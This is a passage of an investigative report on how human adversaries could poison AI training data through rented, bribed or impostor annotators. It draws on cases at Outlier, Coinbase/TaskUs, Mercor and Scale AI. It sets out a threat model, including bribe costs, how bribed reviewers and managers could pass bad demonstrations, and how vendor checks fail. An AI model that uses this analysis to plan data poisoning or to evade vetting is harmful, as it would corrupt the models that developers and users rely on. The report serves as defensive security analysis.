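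Victor said that he could do maths, chemistry and biology. When Tudor asked for proof, he showed a Canadian account he had worked on the week before. The account had no tasks that week. He thought 40 per cent was "not bad", although the Canadian owner gave him 50. He said he had stayed on the platform because he did good work, and he thought Outlier suspended accounts mostly for bad work.

Jonathan, a maths specialist in Nairobi, had worked on an Italian account until the project disappeared. He sent images that included dates and project names.

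Mugo offered a team with people for maths, physics and chemistry. He claimed to be a project leader at Remotasks, which is unlikely because Remotasks had left the country. He had workers but no accounts for them, because Outlier kept marking his accounts as fraudulent, for reasons he had not worked out, and had blocked 40 of them.

Victor's and Jonathan's images are the best direct evidence that people do real annotation work through rented accounts, but they are not conclusive. Both men wanted a job from Tudor, and images can be faked. The original Facebook post also included a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard, to attract customers. But someone making up work experience would have little reason to add that his account was empty or that his project had vanished, and both details match what legitimate Outlier workers told AlgorithmWatch about long waits and sudden cancellations.

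Mugo's figure of 40 is harder to judge, because it explained why he needed Tudor and also made his operation sound large. Still, an American student in Germany who worked for Outlier said independently that the company had started banning many more people and was investigating the Facebook rings. Outlier told the reporters that it investigates suspicious accounts and closes them where necessary.

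### How much of this is real

Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake annotation accounts. After its reporters alerted Meta, the company removed about 40 "groups and pieces of content", as Briefly quotes the article. Because the 40 included posts as well as groups, Meta may have initially left well over 60 of the groups in place. Meta said it was still investigating.

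Much of the trade takes place on Facebook and WhatsApp, which Meta owns. In 2025 Meta also invested $14 billion in Scale AI, one of the companies the trade harms, so it has a commercial reason to act against the trade in annotation accounts that it lacks for courier accounts. Yet groups with names that make their purpose clear have been easy to find in both markets. Tech Transparency Project reported that Facebook's search bar suggested "uber account for rent" to anyone who began typing "uber account".

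These counts are a poor guide to the number of hidden workers. The same people join several groups, many members are buyers or swindlers, and some have probably never completed a deal, so a hundred groups of 1,000 members each would not mean 100,000 hidden workers. Nobody has published the number of rented accounts on any annotation platform. An outsider could estimate it only with the vendor's records of blocked accounts, which would leave out any accounts the vendor had missed.

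The strongest corroboration comes from internal Scale AI documents seen by Business Insider, which show that the company had struggled for years with fraudulent and duplicate accounts and with users who hid their location. A vendor has no obvious motive to exaggerate that problem in its own files. Together with the workers' images, the documents make it very likely that some people annotate for large AI developers under other people's names. We can't tell from this evidence whether they make up one in twenty annotators or one in a thousand.

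### The price of access

Almost all publicly available prices for annotation accounts are asking prices, and the one recorded purchase was a fraud. Prices in related markets help to check whether the prices offered on Facebook are plausible.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines 303 job advertisements from RentAHuman.ai, a site where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) can advertise jobs and pay people to do them. The advertisements were collected on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site opened. Eight of them asked people to create accounts for someone else. One poster offered $12 to $15 for a new email account with a linked phone service, and wanted up to 100 of them. Another advertisement offered $150 for a verified account on a financial platform.

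The paper's abstract gives a median of $25 per worker for the abuses it describes. In the body, $25 is the median for jobs of every kind on the site, and the median for account fraud is $13. Posters had filled only 0.8 to 2.4 per cent of the 12,049 places they advertised, depending on which of the paper's counts is used, so the prices show what posters were willing to offer, not what a completed deal costs. None of the paper's examples involves an annotation account.

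The advertisements still attracted many applicants, with 87 people applying for 15 places in the email job and 35 applying for the financial accounts. Another advertisement offered a native English speaker $60 an hour, or $1,800 for 30 hours, to pose as another person in job interviews and daily team meetings. A related one drew 72 applications. At that rate, a stand-in would cost much more than an account, though the stand-in might need to work far fewer hours on an annotation platform with automated interviews and no daily meetings.

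| What is on offer | Asking price | What is known about delivery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Outlier account | $70, rising to $150 | Buyer paid $100 and got nothing | AlgorithmWatch |
| Access to an Indian Outlier account | $25 | Reporters did not buy | AlgorithmWatch |
| Work on another person's Outlier account | Owner keeps 50 to 60 per cent of earnings | Two workers showed images of recent work | AlgorithmWatch |
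| Rented Uber Eats account | From $65 | Unknown | Fortune |
| Verified financial account | $150 | 35 applicants, no recorded deal | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| Email account with phone service | $12 to $15 | 87 applicants for one advertisement, no recorded deal | Mehta and Deshkumar |

The financial account is the closest comparison for an Outlier account, because both require a real person's identity. An email account requires much less and has long been cheap. In 2011, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues reported in *Dirty Jobs* that anyone could buy 1,000 phone-verified Gmail accounts for $300. They also found that about 29 per cent of the jobs they sampled on Freelancer.com supported some kind of abuse of online services.

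Fraud raises the real price of an account, but not by enough to stop a well-funded buyer. If nine purchases in ten were scams and each purchase cost the $100 that the reporters lost, a working account would cost $1,000. Twenty would cost $20,000, about a third more than the laptop host in Nashville charged for roughly a year. The buyer would also need some 200 negotiations like the one with Rehan, so time and attention would probably limit an adversary more than money would.

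Renting an account could be even cheaper. Victor and the others did not offer to pay Tudor anything in advance, because the owner's share comes out of the wages. An adversary who answered an advertisement like Tudor's would only need to persuade the owner that they could do the work. At John's rate of $15 an hour, the hidden worker would receive between $6 and $7.50 of the client's money, which would cover part of the cost of the attack.

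### What an adversary would gain

The trade would give a planted annotator good cover. The name, country and tax details on the account belong to its owner, who may believe the renter is a chemistry graduate in need of money. As with the North Korean scheme, a vendor that noticed someone else using the account would probably assume a financial motive and close it. Even if the vendor also checked the work for deliberate errors, it would have the owner's name and not the adversary's.

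The trade would also give an adversary a supply of accounts and labour. Some owners prefer to let others work for them, and annotators in Europe and North America receive unsolicited emails from people who offer to take over their accounts for a share of the pay. A hostile recruiter could send the same email without arousing much suspicion. Organisers like Mugo already manage teams with scientific skills. An adversary could take over such a team by paying its leader, though each worker given unusual instructions could reveal the scheme.

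Control over many accounts could also undermine redundancy. If one organiser runs 40 accounts, a vendor may believe it has three independent opinions on an item when two come from people who take orders from that organiser.

The advantages are much smaller given how long the accounts last and how much work they get. Rehan delivered nothing, Mugo's accounts were gone, and Victor and Jonathan had both run out of tasks. Accounts could also fail together, because those from one organiser may share whatever feature led Outlier to block Mugo's 40. A buyer who got all their accounts from Mugo could have lost them all without either of them knowing why.

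Mindrift, another platform where people train AI models, warns that buyers have no guarantee that an account will work and no way to get a refund, and that the original owner gets blocked. Mindrift has an interest in discouraging the trade, but its warning matches what happened to Bartolome. It may also ask for proof of identity at any time, even during a task, and a buyer whose seller has vanished could then lose the account. A rental should last longer, because the owner still earns from it and has a reason to cooperate. This is probably one reason the workers who answered Tudor talked about percentages, while the sellers who asked for a fixed sum offered either a poorly paid account or one that never arrived.

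A buyer normally couldn't choose the client either. The offers that AlgorithmWatch recorded mention countries, hourly rates and subjects, but not Google, Meta or any other developer. Outlier also hides its clients behind code names, such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics. Most sellers probably don't know whose model their account is helping to train.

Some project and client names have leaked. Jonathan showed Tudor, a stranger, the names of his projects, and AlgorithmWatch obtained an internal document that lists Google as a client. Someone who learned which code name belonged to which developer could ask for workers with access to that project. But Jonathan's project had already ended by the time he showed it to Tudor, and a buyer who found the right project would still need to finish negotiating before it ended.

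## Bribed contractors in the Coinbase breach

An adversary who bribes a genuine annotator does not need a rented account, because the annotator has passed the identity check, has a work record and may already be on the right project. No public case of this exists in data annotation, but in customer support, criminals paid outsourced workers for customer records from Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange.

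### What the workers sold

Support agents need to see customers' accounts to help them. Coinbase (2025) told American securities regulators that criminals had paid several support workers outside the United States to copy information from the systems they used for work. The information included names, addresses, images of passports and driving licences, account balances and the last four digits of Social Security numbers. The workers could not reach passwords or customers' money, so the criminals posed as Coinbase staff and persuaded customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. One customer says he lost about $400,000.

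At least some of the bribed workers had jobs at TaskUs, a Texas company that uses workers in lower-wage countries to provide customer support for technology firms. It had worked for Coinbase since 2017. Claims Journal's *Sources Say Coinbase Breach Linked to Customer Data Leak in India* (2025), a Reuters report, describes how TaskUs caught a worker in the Indian city of Indore photographing her work screen with her own phone in January 2025. According to former employees, she and a suspected accomplice were passing customer data to hackers for bribes. More than 200 people at TaskUs soon lost their jobs.

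The organisers appear to have been teenagers and people in their twenties from a loose criminal network called "the Comm". Weiss (2025), in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*, reports the allegations of customers suing TaskUs and the company's response, which differ on how far the scheme spread.

| | Coinbase | TaskUs | Customers suing TaskUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the thefts | Late December 2024 | No public date | September 2024 |
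| People involved | "Multiple contractors or employees" in support roles abroad | Two of its own workers, plus people at Coinbase and at other outsourcing firms | Two recruiters, the colleagues they brought in, team leaders and operations managers |
| Discovery | Its own monitoring caught separate incidents in the months before May 2025 | It reported its two workers to the client immediately | One worker's phone held data on more than 10,000 customers |

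TaskUs has a reason to give a low number of bribed workers, and the customers seeking damages from it have a reason to give a high one. Weiss puts the number of dismissals in Indore at 226, and the customers allege that TaskUs could not identify everyone involved. If so, some of the 226 were probably innocent, and the number of dismissals is a poor estimate of how many people took bribes. The phone held data on about one in seven of the more than 69,000 customers affected by the breach.

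### Detection and cost

Coinbase's security monitoring detected support workers opening customer records "without business need", and the company dismissed those workers. It treated these as separate incidents until 11 May 2025, when the criminals emailed to demand money for keeping the data private. Coinbase then concluded that the incidents were part of one campaign. The email came four months after TaskUs caught the worker in Indore, and eight months after the thefts began if the customers' date is right.

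The criminals emailed Coinbase a demand for $20 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. A saboteur would have no reason to send such an email, so an AI developer that had found a few bad annotators might never learn that they worked for the same person.

Coinbase first estimated that the breach would cost $180 million to $400 million. In 2025 it paid $311.2 million for customer reimbursements and direct legal costs, according to the annual filing reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). It recovered a net $25.2 million in the first half of 2026, according to a later quarterly report (Coinbase, 2026), which lowers the total to roughly $286 million. Coinbase also ended its relationship with TaskUs and moved some support jobs from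 outsourcing firms to its own employees.

### Arrests and lawsuits

In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that a former customer service agent had been arrested in India, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025). Armstrong thanked the Hyderabad police but gave no details of the person's role, according to LexisNexis' *Coinbase CEO says ex-employee arrested in India*. Hyderabad is hundreds of kilometres from Indore, so the arrest may concern a different group of workers.

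A customer filed a proposed class action against TaskUs in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase’s Customer Service Provider Sued Over Data Breach* (2025). In August, the federal Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation sent the suits against Coinbase to a single judge in New York. Its *Transfer Order* (2025) notes that TaskUs wanted the case against it kept out. A month later, a judge in Manhattan said that TaskUs would be a "major participant" in the combined litigation, according to Brush's *Coinbase Vendor Called 'Major' Cog In 'Insider Bribery' MDL* (2025).

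By February 2026, Coinbase was preparing to ask the court to send the customers' claims to private arbitration (Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, *Transfer Order*, 2026). If the court agrees, much of the evidence about how the bribery worked may never become public. A limited search up to December 2026 found no settlement or later ruling.

TaskUs had faced a similar accusation before. In *Baton v. Ledger SAS*, customers of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, allege that two "rogue" TaskUs employees conspired with a man in California to take their data. Ledger used Shopify for online sales, and Shopify used TaskUs. Similarly, if an AI developer's vendor subcontracts work, the developer's data could be handled by workers at a company it did not hire.

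Although the Coinbase and Ledger cases concern only customer support, TaskUs also sells AI data services, which include labelling data to train machine-learning models. Its annual reports list these services as one of three lines of business, alongside customer support and content moderation.

### The bribe and the salary

TaskUs's support agents in India typically earn $500 to $700 a month, according to teiss' *Bribery scheme at Indian call center linked to $400 million Coinbase data*. The newsletter writer White gives a lower figure of less than $5,000 a year for Coinbase's overseas agents. The customers suing TaskUs say the criminals paid $200 for each photograph. At that price, an agent could make at least a month's pay from three or four photographs.

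The customers also say that one worker sometimes took as many as 200 photographs in a day. At $200 each, that would have earned her $40,000, or roughly five to seven years' salary. The criminals are unlikely to have paid this much for long. At that price, one photograph of every affected customer would have cost about $14 million, which is most of the ransom they later demanded. They may have paid only for the photographs they wanted, or the $200 figure may be wrong. But even at $20 each, 25 to 35 photographs would have doubled a worker's monthly pay.

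The criminals could afford high prices because a single record might lead to a large theft. A corrupted preference label can't be resold, so only someone who wanted to make the model worse, and had money to spend on that, would pay for one.

A bribe needn't be large. Doubling the median American data worker's income of $22,620 a year for six months would cost $11,310, less than the laptop host in Nashville charged the North Korean scheme. Six months is also about how long one person with steady work would need to write 250 demonstrations at four hours each. Doubling the pay of an expert who earned $75 an hour would cost about $78,000 over the same period. Both figures rest on a guess that doubling someone's pay would be enough to persuade them.

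Finding a willing worker may be harder than paying one. A false applicant can apply elsewhere after a rejection, but an annotator who turns down a bribe can report it. A recruiter would therefore do better to start with small, innocent-looking requests or to recruit through a friend. The customers say that in Indore, an accomplice and the worker with the phone recruited their own colleagues.

Bribed workers also have more to lose than impostors, because the vendor knows their real names and the police can find them. An annotator in Ohio who takes a bribe risks prosecution and could reveal who paid, while a North Korean programmer in Shenyang can abandon a false identity.

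### Twitter and Saudi Arabia

The Coinbase criminals wanted money, but governments have paid insiders too. In November 2019 American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. According to court records, Abouammo, who managed partnerships with media figures in the Middle East, received a luxury watch and at least $200,000. Alzabarah, an engineer whose job did not require him to see users' private information, looked up the data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. He flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022.

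Twitter had hired both men as employees under their own names, so a better identity check would have made no difference. The case is good evidence that a state will recruit employees of an American technology company who have something it wants. But Saudi Arabia wanted information about its critics, and neither man was accused of damaging Twitter's product.

### Why corrupting data is harder than stealing it

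A support worker who photographs one customer's record has already given the adversary something useful, and the company can't get the record back by dismissing her the next day. An annotator who submits one bad demonstration has probably achieved nothing, because the adversary needs many bad items to survive review and reach the model. The vendor also normally has to record who wrote each item in order to pay for it.

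The client can use that record to repair the damage. It can delete everything the annotator wrote if it discovers the bribe before training, but it may have to retrain part of the model if it finds out later. An annotator who lasted four months, as the worker in Indore did if the customers' dates are right, could write about 170 demonstrations at ten a week. The client might therefore have a chance to step in before a single corrupt annotator had written 250, but five working at the same rate would reach that total in about five weeks.

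Someone who bribed annotators would also have trouble checking that they had done what they were paid to do. A photograph of a customer's account proves that the contractor delivered the data, so a briber can easily pay for each one. An annotator can send a picture of a bad answer, but the picture does not prove that the annotator submitted the answer, that a reviewer accepted it or that the client used it. The annotator could take the money and keep submitting good answers. The briber could ask for an effect visible in the finished model, such as a strange reply to a rare phrase, but could not test for it until the model was released.

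But corrupt workers are probably harder to detect in annotation. Coinbase could check whether the records an agent opened belonged to customers the agent was supposed to be helping. An annotator opens only the items that the vendor assigns, so there is no unauthorised access to notice. The only offence is giving deliberately bad answers, which can pass for honest ones. The vendor's best clue might be a decline in the work of someone who used to do it well, but a worker who was corrupt from the first day would show no such decline.

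### Annotator, reviewer or manager

An ordinary annotator would be the cheapest person to bribe and the easiest to find, because anyone can post in the online groups where annotators discuss their work. But an annotator controls only the items assigned to them, cannot choose the client and may run out of tasks soon after taking the bribe. An adversary targeting a particular developer would have to find someone already working on that developer's project and hope that the project lasts.

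A bribed reviewer could approve bad work. Some reviewers on the OpenAI projects that Cox described are contractors too, so bribing them may not cost much more than bribing annotators. How much a bribed reviewer helps depends on how the vendor distributes finished items. If a project assigned items at random among 20 reviewers, a bribed reviewer would see one in twenty of a bribed annotator's items, or about one every two weeks at ten demonstrations a week. The pair would need almost ten years to get 250 items past review together, although honest reviewers might miss some of the annotator's other bad items.

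A malicious reviewer is much more dangerous if the vendor lets reviewers edit the items they approve. If each review took half an hour, a full-time reviewer would handle 80 demonstrations a week and could alter 250 in just over three weeks. The altered items would also carry other people's names, unless the vendor logged edits separately.

For an adversary targeting a particular developer, the most valuable person to bribe would be a project manager who assigns work. The manager may know which client a code name refers to, and can add accomplices to the project and send their work to a bribed reviewer. This would remove the main obstacle for planted annotators, which is the vendor's control over who receives which tasks. A manager who writes the instructions could also mislead hundreds of honest annotators, for example by telling them to reward a certain kind of wrong answer. That would be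 riskier, because every annotator would read the instruction and the client might ask where it came from.

Managers are fewer, probably better paid and in closer contact with the client, so approaching one is more likely to go wrong. But a government could afford the bribe if it were close to the $200,000 that Abouammo received. The customers cite a former employee who claims that team leaders and operations managers at TaskUs took part in the thefts, which TaskUs denies. Managers at annotation vendors can face temptations too, as the Mercor fraud case in the next section illustrates. A corrupt manager would also be a risk to the adversary, since a confession could expose every accomplice the manager had placed.

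## Suspected impostors and an insider's fraud at Mercor

Former Mercor employees say one of its managers used his control over the account of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bring in people he chose. Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) first reported this on 15 April and also described employees' suspicions that North Korean operatives had worked at Mercor. No other public case comes as close to planted annotators, but the manager's reported motive was money, and nobody has reported that he, his recruits or the suspected North Koreans corrupted any data.

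### The manager of the Anthropic account

Early in 2026 Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told his staff of more than 200 that an employee had embezzled company funds and no longer worked there. He did not name the employee or give the amount. Forbes learned that the employee was an early hire who led the Anthropic account. Former colleagues said he had recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Someone reported him in late December 2025, after it emerged that Mercor had paid contractors on several projects more than it had billed Anthropic.

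*New troubles at Mercor*, which the San Francisco news site Gazetteer SF published a month later, gives a former employee's explanation. The manager was 23 and was running a project that required doctoral-level computer science. The only such expert he knew was his father, so his father did "most of the project". Mercor's payroll system could not make daily payments, so the manager often paid the project's contractors through a payment app and recorded the money as "special bonuses". The former employee said this was an open secret for most of 2025.

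Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said that the company had recovered the fraudulent payments, that customers had lost no money and that the founders had not known about the bonuses. Anthropic and the manager declined to comment.

| Claim | Who says so | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| An employee made fraudulent bonus payments | Mercor's spokesperson and four people familiar with the staff meeting | Mercor confirms it |
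| He led the Anthropic account and paid his father and brother | Several unnamed former employees | Fairly firm, but no one has confirmed it on the record |
| Mercor paid contractors more than it billed Anthropic, which did not know of the fraud | Two unnamed sources | Unconfirmed |
| The father did most of one project | One unnamed former employee | Weak |
| North Koreans worked at Mercor with stolen credentials | Unnamed sources who describe what employees suspected | A suspicion |

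It is unclear from the two articles how much of the money was stolen. If the father did expert work for months, some of the money may have been pay that went through an improper channel, though Mercor's word "fraudulent" suggests something worse. The difference hardly matters for the safety of the data, because in both versions a manager chose who would work for a particular client and paid them without effective oversight.

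The claim about the father matters more. If the former employee is right, one man the manager had picked wrote most of the data for a project at a leading AI developer. Katya's first project had hundreds of people, so a planted annotator there would have written well under 1 per cent of the data.

### What a manager could do for an adversary

The manager at Mercor had the powers an adversary would want to buy. He knew who the client was, could bring in new people, and reportedly gave more of the work to his father than to anyone else.

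The fraud came to light because a new hire noticed suspicious bonuses and Mercor's payments didn't match its bills. A manager who wanted to damage the model could have avoided both clues by paying his recruits the normal rate, and the only evidence would then have been in the work itself.

Some of the weakness may have been specific to a young company. One former employee told Gazetteer SF that Mercor had no policies on authorising expenses or payments until the autumn of 2025. Mercor says it has revised its policies as it has grown. But it still has few people to supervise its annotators. It has about 200 staff and 30,000 professionals working in a given week, or about 150 annotators per employee, and many of those employees presumably don't manage projects.

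Account managers could be expensive to bribe. Former staff said one on an OpenAI project was due a bonus of "several hundred thousand dollars" in cash and shares, which is probably more than the $200,000 Abouammo is known to have received from Saudi Arabia. But they said Mercor fired him the day before the bonus was due and never paid it. Mercor says it bases such decisions on performance and business needs. A manager who felt cheated of that much money might accept a smaller bribe.

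The client may still be able to trace the work of a corrupt manager's recruits. Mercor says many of its customers run projects on their own platforms, so they can keep their own record of which account wrote each item. But they would depend on the vendor to identify the person behind each account.

### The suspected North Koreans

Forbes, citing multiple unnamed sources, reported that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives had used stolen credentials to get past the identity checks and work for the company. The article's headline refers to "North Korean Infiltration", which is stronger than its evidence.

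The "stolen credentials" may have been other people's identity documents, in which case the operatives applied with them and Mercor's checks failed at sign-up. They may also have been the logins of annotators Mercor had already approved, which would mean the checks worked and someone else took over the accounts afterwards.

The suspicion is plausible, given how many companies the North Korean scheme has got into. But the employees could have been wrong about who the impostors were, since a vendor could easily mistake a Kenyan using a rented Canadian account for a North Korean. Mercor very likely had some impostors, but the public evidence that any were North Korean is weak.

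### How an expert-data platform vets people

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of Dzieza's feature, describes how Katya joined Mercor. She clicked on a LinkedIn post from a company called Crossing Hurdles offering copywriting work from $45 an hour, which took her to a Mercor page. An AI interviewer called Melvin, a faceless male voice, asked her specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later she was offered a job, subject to the usual background check and monitoring software.

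**The résumé** is only the applicant's own account of their identity and skills. Fortune (2025) reported that Socure, which sells identity checks, had received a stream of fake résumés for programming jobs, all listing experience at famous companies such as Amazon, Google and Netflix. One applicant, "Anthony from Staten Island", got as far as a video interview for a senior post.

A false résumé may be even more useful at Mercor, because the AI interviewer bases its questions on it. An applicant who invents a career therefore also chooses the interview topics. A human interviewer from the same profession might know the supposed employer and ask about something the applicant had not prepared.

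**The video interview** gives the vendor a recording of a face and a voice. The vendor can compare these with an identity document, or with the person who joins a call months later. This helps only if the face is real and the vendor makes the comparison.

*Job applicants are using deepfake AI to trick recruiters* (Morse, 2025) describes an experiment by Pindrop, which sells fraud detection. The company advertised for a senior developer and concluded that roughly 100 of the 827 applicants had used fake identities. The article also cites a survey in which 17 per cent of hiring managers had met candidates who used deepfakes (AI-made imitations of a face or voice) in video interviews. The share of candidates who do this must be far lower, since a manager may interview dozens of people and meet only one impostor.

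Interviews have also become a weaker test of expertise. Proof's *1,000 Companies in 3 Months* (2026), a vendor's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes North Koreans who used AI to write their résumés, supply answers during live interviews and change their faces on camera. Some of them got jobs. Proof has a commercial interest in the subject, but the Journal worked from emails, browser histories and screen recordings taken from the operatives' computers, which are much better evidence than a recruiter's impression. Mascellino's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (2026) reports that the security company Nisos also found AI-assisted interviews when it infiltrated a North Korean cell.

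Some of Mercor's tasks are probably a better test of expertise than its interview. Clients often want questions that their models can't yet answer, and someone who needed a chatbot to get through the interview would struggle to write them. But the retail specialist who switched off her monitoring software used chatbots for this kind of task. A well-funded adversary could also recruit real chemists or lawyers, who would pass any test of expertise honestly.

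The background check can confirm that a person with a certain name exists and has no criminal record, but it can't establish who will do the work. It can also confirm a degree or a past job, but only if the checker contacts the university or employer.

A second Fortune article (2025) describes recruiters called "the Bens", who wanted a man named Raney to appear at video meetings while they did nearly all the work. They told him they wanted his real identity to get past background checks, but they also gave him an invented career in which he had built software for tracking ambulances. A search of criminal records would have found the real Raney and missed the false career, which a call to the supposed employer might have exposed. Thorough checks are therefore especially important for projects that need experts.

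**The monitoring software** records a worker's computer activity to the second and prompts them to confirm they are still working if they stop typing for a few minutes. Vendors say they need it to count hours accurately and to catch people who use AI. It can show that work was done on a particular computer, but not who did it. It can reveal a chatbot open in another window, which is indirect evidence about the worker's expertise. It would not reveal sabotage, since typing a deliberately wrong answer looks the same as typing an honest one.

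Honest workers also switch it off. Chris, a television writer in Dzieza's feature, did this while reading instructions to seem faster, and again when he exceeded the time limit and kept working without pay. If many annotators do the same, a gap in the record is poor evidence that a worker is hiding something.

Meeting applicants in person would catch many more impostors. Dawid Moczadło, a founder of the security company Vidoc, told Morse that he now pays candidates to spend at least one full day at the office before he hires them. Paying 30,000 annotators $45 an hour for an eight-hour day would cost $10.8 million before travel. That is about 13 per cent of Mercor's monthly revenue of $83.3 million in September 2025, though much of that revenue goes to the annotators. The delay might be a bigger obstacle than the money. Katya had 45 minutes before her second project, which is too little time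 for any vendor to fly someone to an office.

### The breach of March 2026

Mercor's vetting produces a large store of personal information, and an intruder got into it in March 2026. The attack began with LiteLLM, a free software component programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP hid code in LiteLLM that collected passwords and other credentials from any system that installed it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the malicious code was gone within hours of its discovery. But the intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026).

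Mercor was the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that the LiteLLM attack had affected it, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks cyberattacks. Lapsus$, a gang known for extortion, then claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by a law firm about a suit against the company, divides the reported haul into three parts:

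- about 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents
- 939 gigabytes of source code and internal systems data
- 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including résumés and Social Security numbers

TechNadu's *Mercor AI Cyberattack Tied to LiteLLM Project Compromise, Lapsus$ Claims Breach* gives the same figures and adds that the identity documents include passports. The matching figures are weak corroboration, because the lawsuit cites press reports, which are based on the gang's claims.

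Some independent evidence supports this. The samples that Lapsus$ published included two videos that appear to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. According to Mercor's documentation, which TechInformed examined, the company stores interview recordings and transcripts. Mercor has confirmed that the intruder downloaded personal data, but the public copy of its notice leaves the type of data blank.

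Reporting on the completed investigation, Mercor (2026) said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had lost sensitive information, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use. The five million figure is misleading because only about 30,000 people work on the platform each week, so most of the experts have probably done little or no work there. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) mentions a class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people. That would be 0.8 per cent of the five million, which Mercor could fairly call a limited subset, but it is more than the number who work on the platform in a week.

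Meta paused its work with Mercor within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. Meta later ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us", unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab or Meta left after June. A planted annotator who wanted to reach Meta through Mercor would have lost the chance as soon as Meta paused its work, while one targeting another developer might have found more work than before.

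The clients seem to have worried mainly about their own secrets. The Next Web's report focuses on the possible exposure of their training methods, which rivals could copy. But the contractors' files may matter more to an adversary who wants to infiltrate another vendor.

### Why stolen documents weaken later checks

An online identity check usually tests whether a document is genuine, whether its details match official or commercial records, and whether the applicant looks like the photograph. An image of a stolen passport can pass the first two tests because the passport is real. The main protection is then the face comparison, and the recorded interviews would give a thief many minutes of the owner's face and voice to imitate.

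Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, said that Mercor had handed criminals "the keys to creating deepfakes of countless people", as quoted in Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. His basic point is sound, because people can replace a stolen password or passport but not their face, voice or date of birth. However, Colman sells protection against this threat, and a convincing live imitation takes more than a recording.

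The files are particularly valuable for getting onto expert projects. A phone call to the university exposes an invented doctorate. With a stolen file, an impostor could claim the career of a real biologist, and the university, the former employers and the background-check company would all confirm it, so a stronger check on credentials would make the false application more convincing. Only a test of the applicant's knowledge or a check of their face could then expose it.

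The Wang ring had used stolen identities for years, so the breach did not create this problem. If North Koreans did work at Mercor, they probably got in before the breach, since Forbes published the suspicion only two weeks after the breach ended. The stolen files would add a large supply of identities that already have professional qualifications.

Mercor offered the people affected two years of credit monitoring, which warns them when someone borrows money in their name. It would probably not warn them about a new account on an annotation platform. Someone whose identity was used this way might find out only when a tax form arrived for income they never earned, or when they applied to the same vendor and learned that an account already existed in their name.

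Emi Chiba, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Fortune (2025) that employers should compare identity documents with selfies and repeat the check periodically after hiring. Repeated checks would catch an identity thief who can pass once but can't keep up the imitation, and an account that has changed hands, but not an account owner who appears for every check and lets someone else do the work.

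## Unqualified workers on Scale AI's project for Google

Impostors at Mercor had to pass an interview and a background check. Former workers on a project that Scale AI ran for Google in 2023 and 2024 say that nobody checked whether annotators had the degrees the job required, and that spammers joined in large numbers. The spammers seem to have wanted only money, but nobody has shown that the suspected impostors at Mercor reached any one known developer's project in such numbers.

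### A programme for experts

Sam Blum of Inc. magazine first reported the story in 2025, using internal Scale AI documents and interviews with former workers. Techmeme's *Internal docs*, a short summary of the article, blames "unqualified independent contractors submitting shoddy work". Landymore gives a fuller account in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

Scale AI called the programme Bulba Experts. Bulba was its code name for Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini, and the experts were supposed to be authorities in their fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors from Scale AI's platforms Remotasks and Outlier filled the programme with spam, which the internal documents described as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". The "thought processes" were presumably the step-by-step reasoning that annotators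 were meant to write themselves for the chatbot to imitate.

A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved the contractors' work, told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody verified the degrees, and that there were "no background checks whatsoever". A former contributor also said that many workers lacked the advanced degrees the tasks often called for. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes the same person as saying that Scale AI "had no authentication at the beginning", which suggests that it added some later.

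If these accounts are right, someone could work on Google's data just by claiming a doctorate they didn't have, without forged documents or a real biologist's identity.

### Bans and a text detector

Former contractors told Inc. that it became almost impossible to catch every spammer, and that many were paid for nonsense. Some spammers Scale AI caught came back after disguising their location, which suggests that it often couldn't recognise a person it had already removed. By contrast, the North Korean ring in the Wang case had to find a new employer before it could reuse a name.

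Memos and guidelines told staff to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. When Remotasks shut down in Kenya in March 2024, it also cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan, according to a Rest of World report summarised by Gold. Scale AI later told AFP that it had closed the Kenyan accounts because their owners had broken its rules, and that it had paid for all completed tasks. A Kenyan association of data labellers disputes the payments and was considering legal action.

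Kenya and Pakistan appear in both the memos and the closures, which fits Scale AI's explanation that it was acting against rule-breakers. But not every annotator in Kenya can have broken the rules, so many honest people probably lost their accounts. The bans would also have worked poorly against anyone prepared to disguise their location or rent an account from an accepted country, and would barely have hindered a well-funded adversary.

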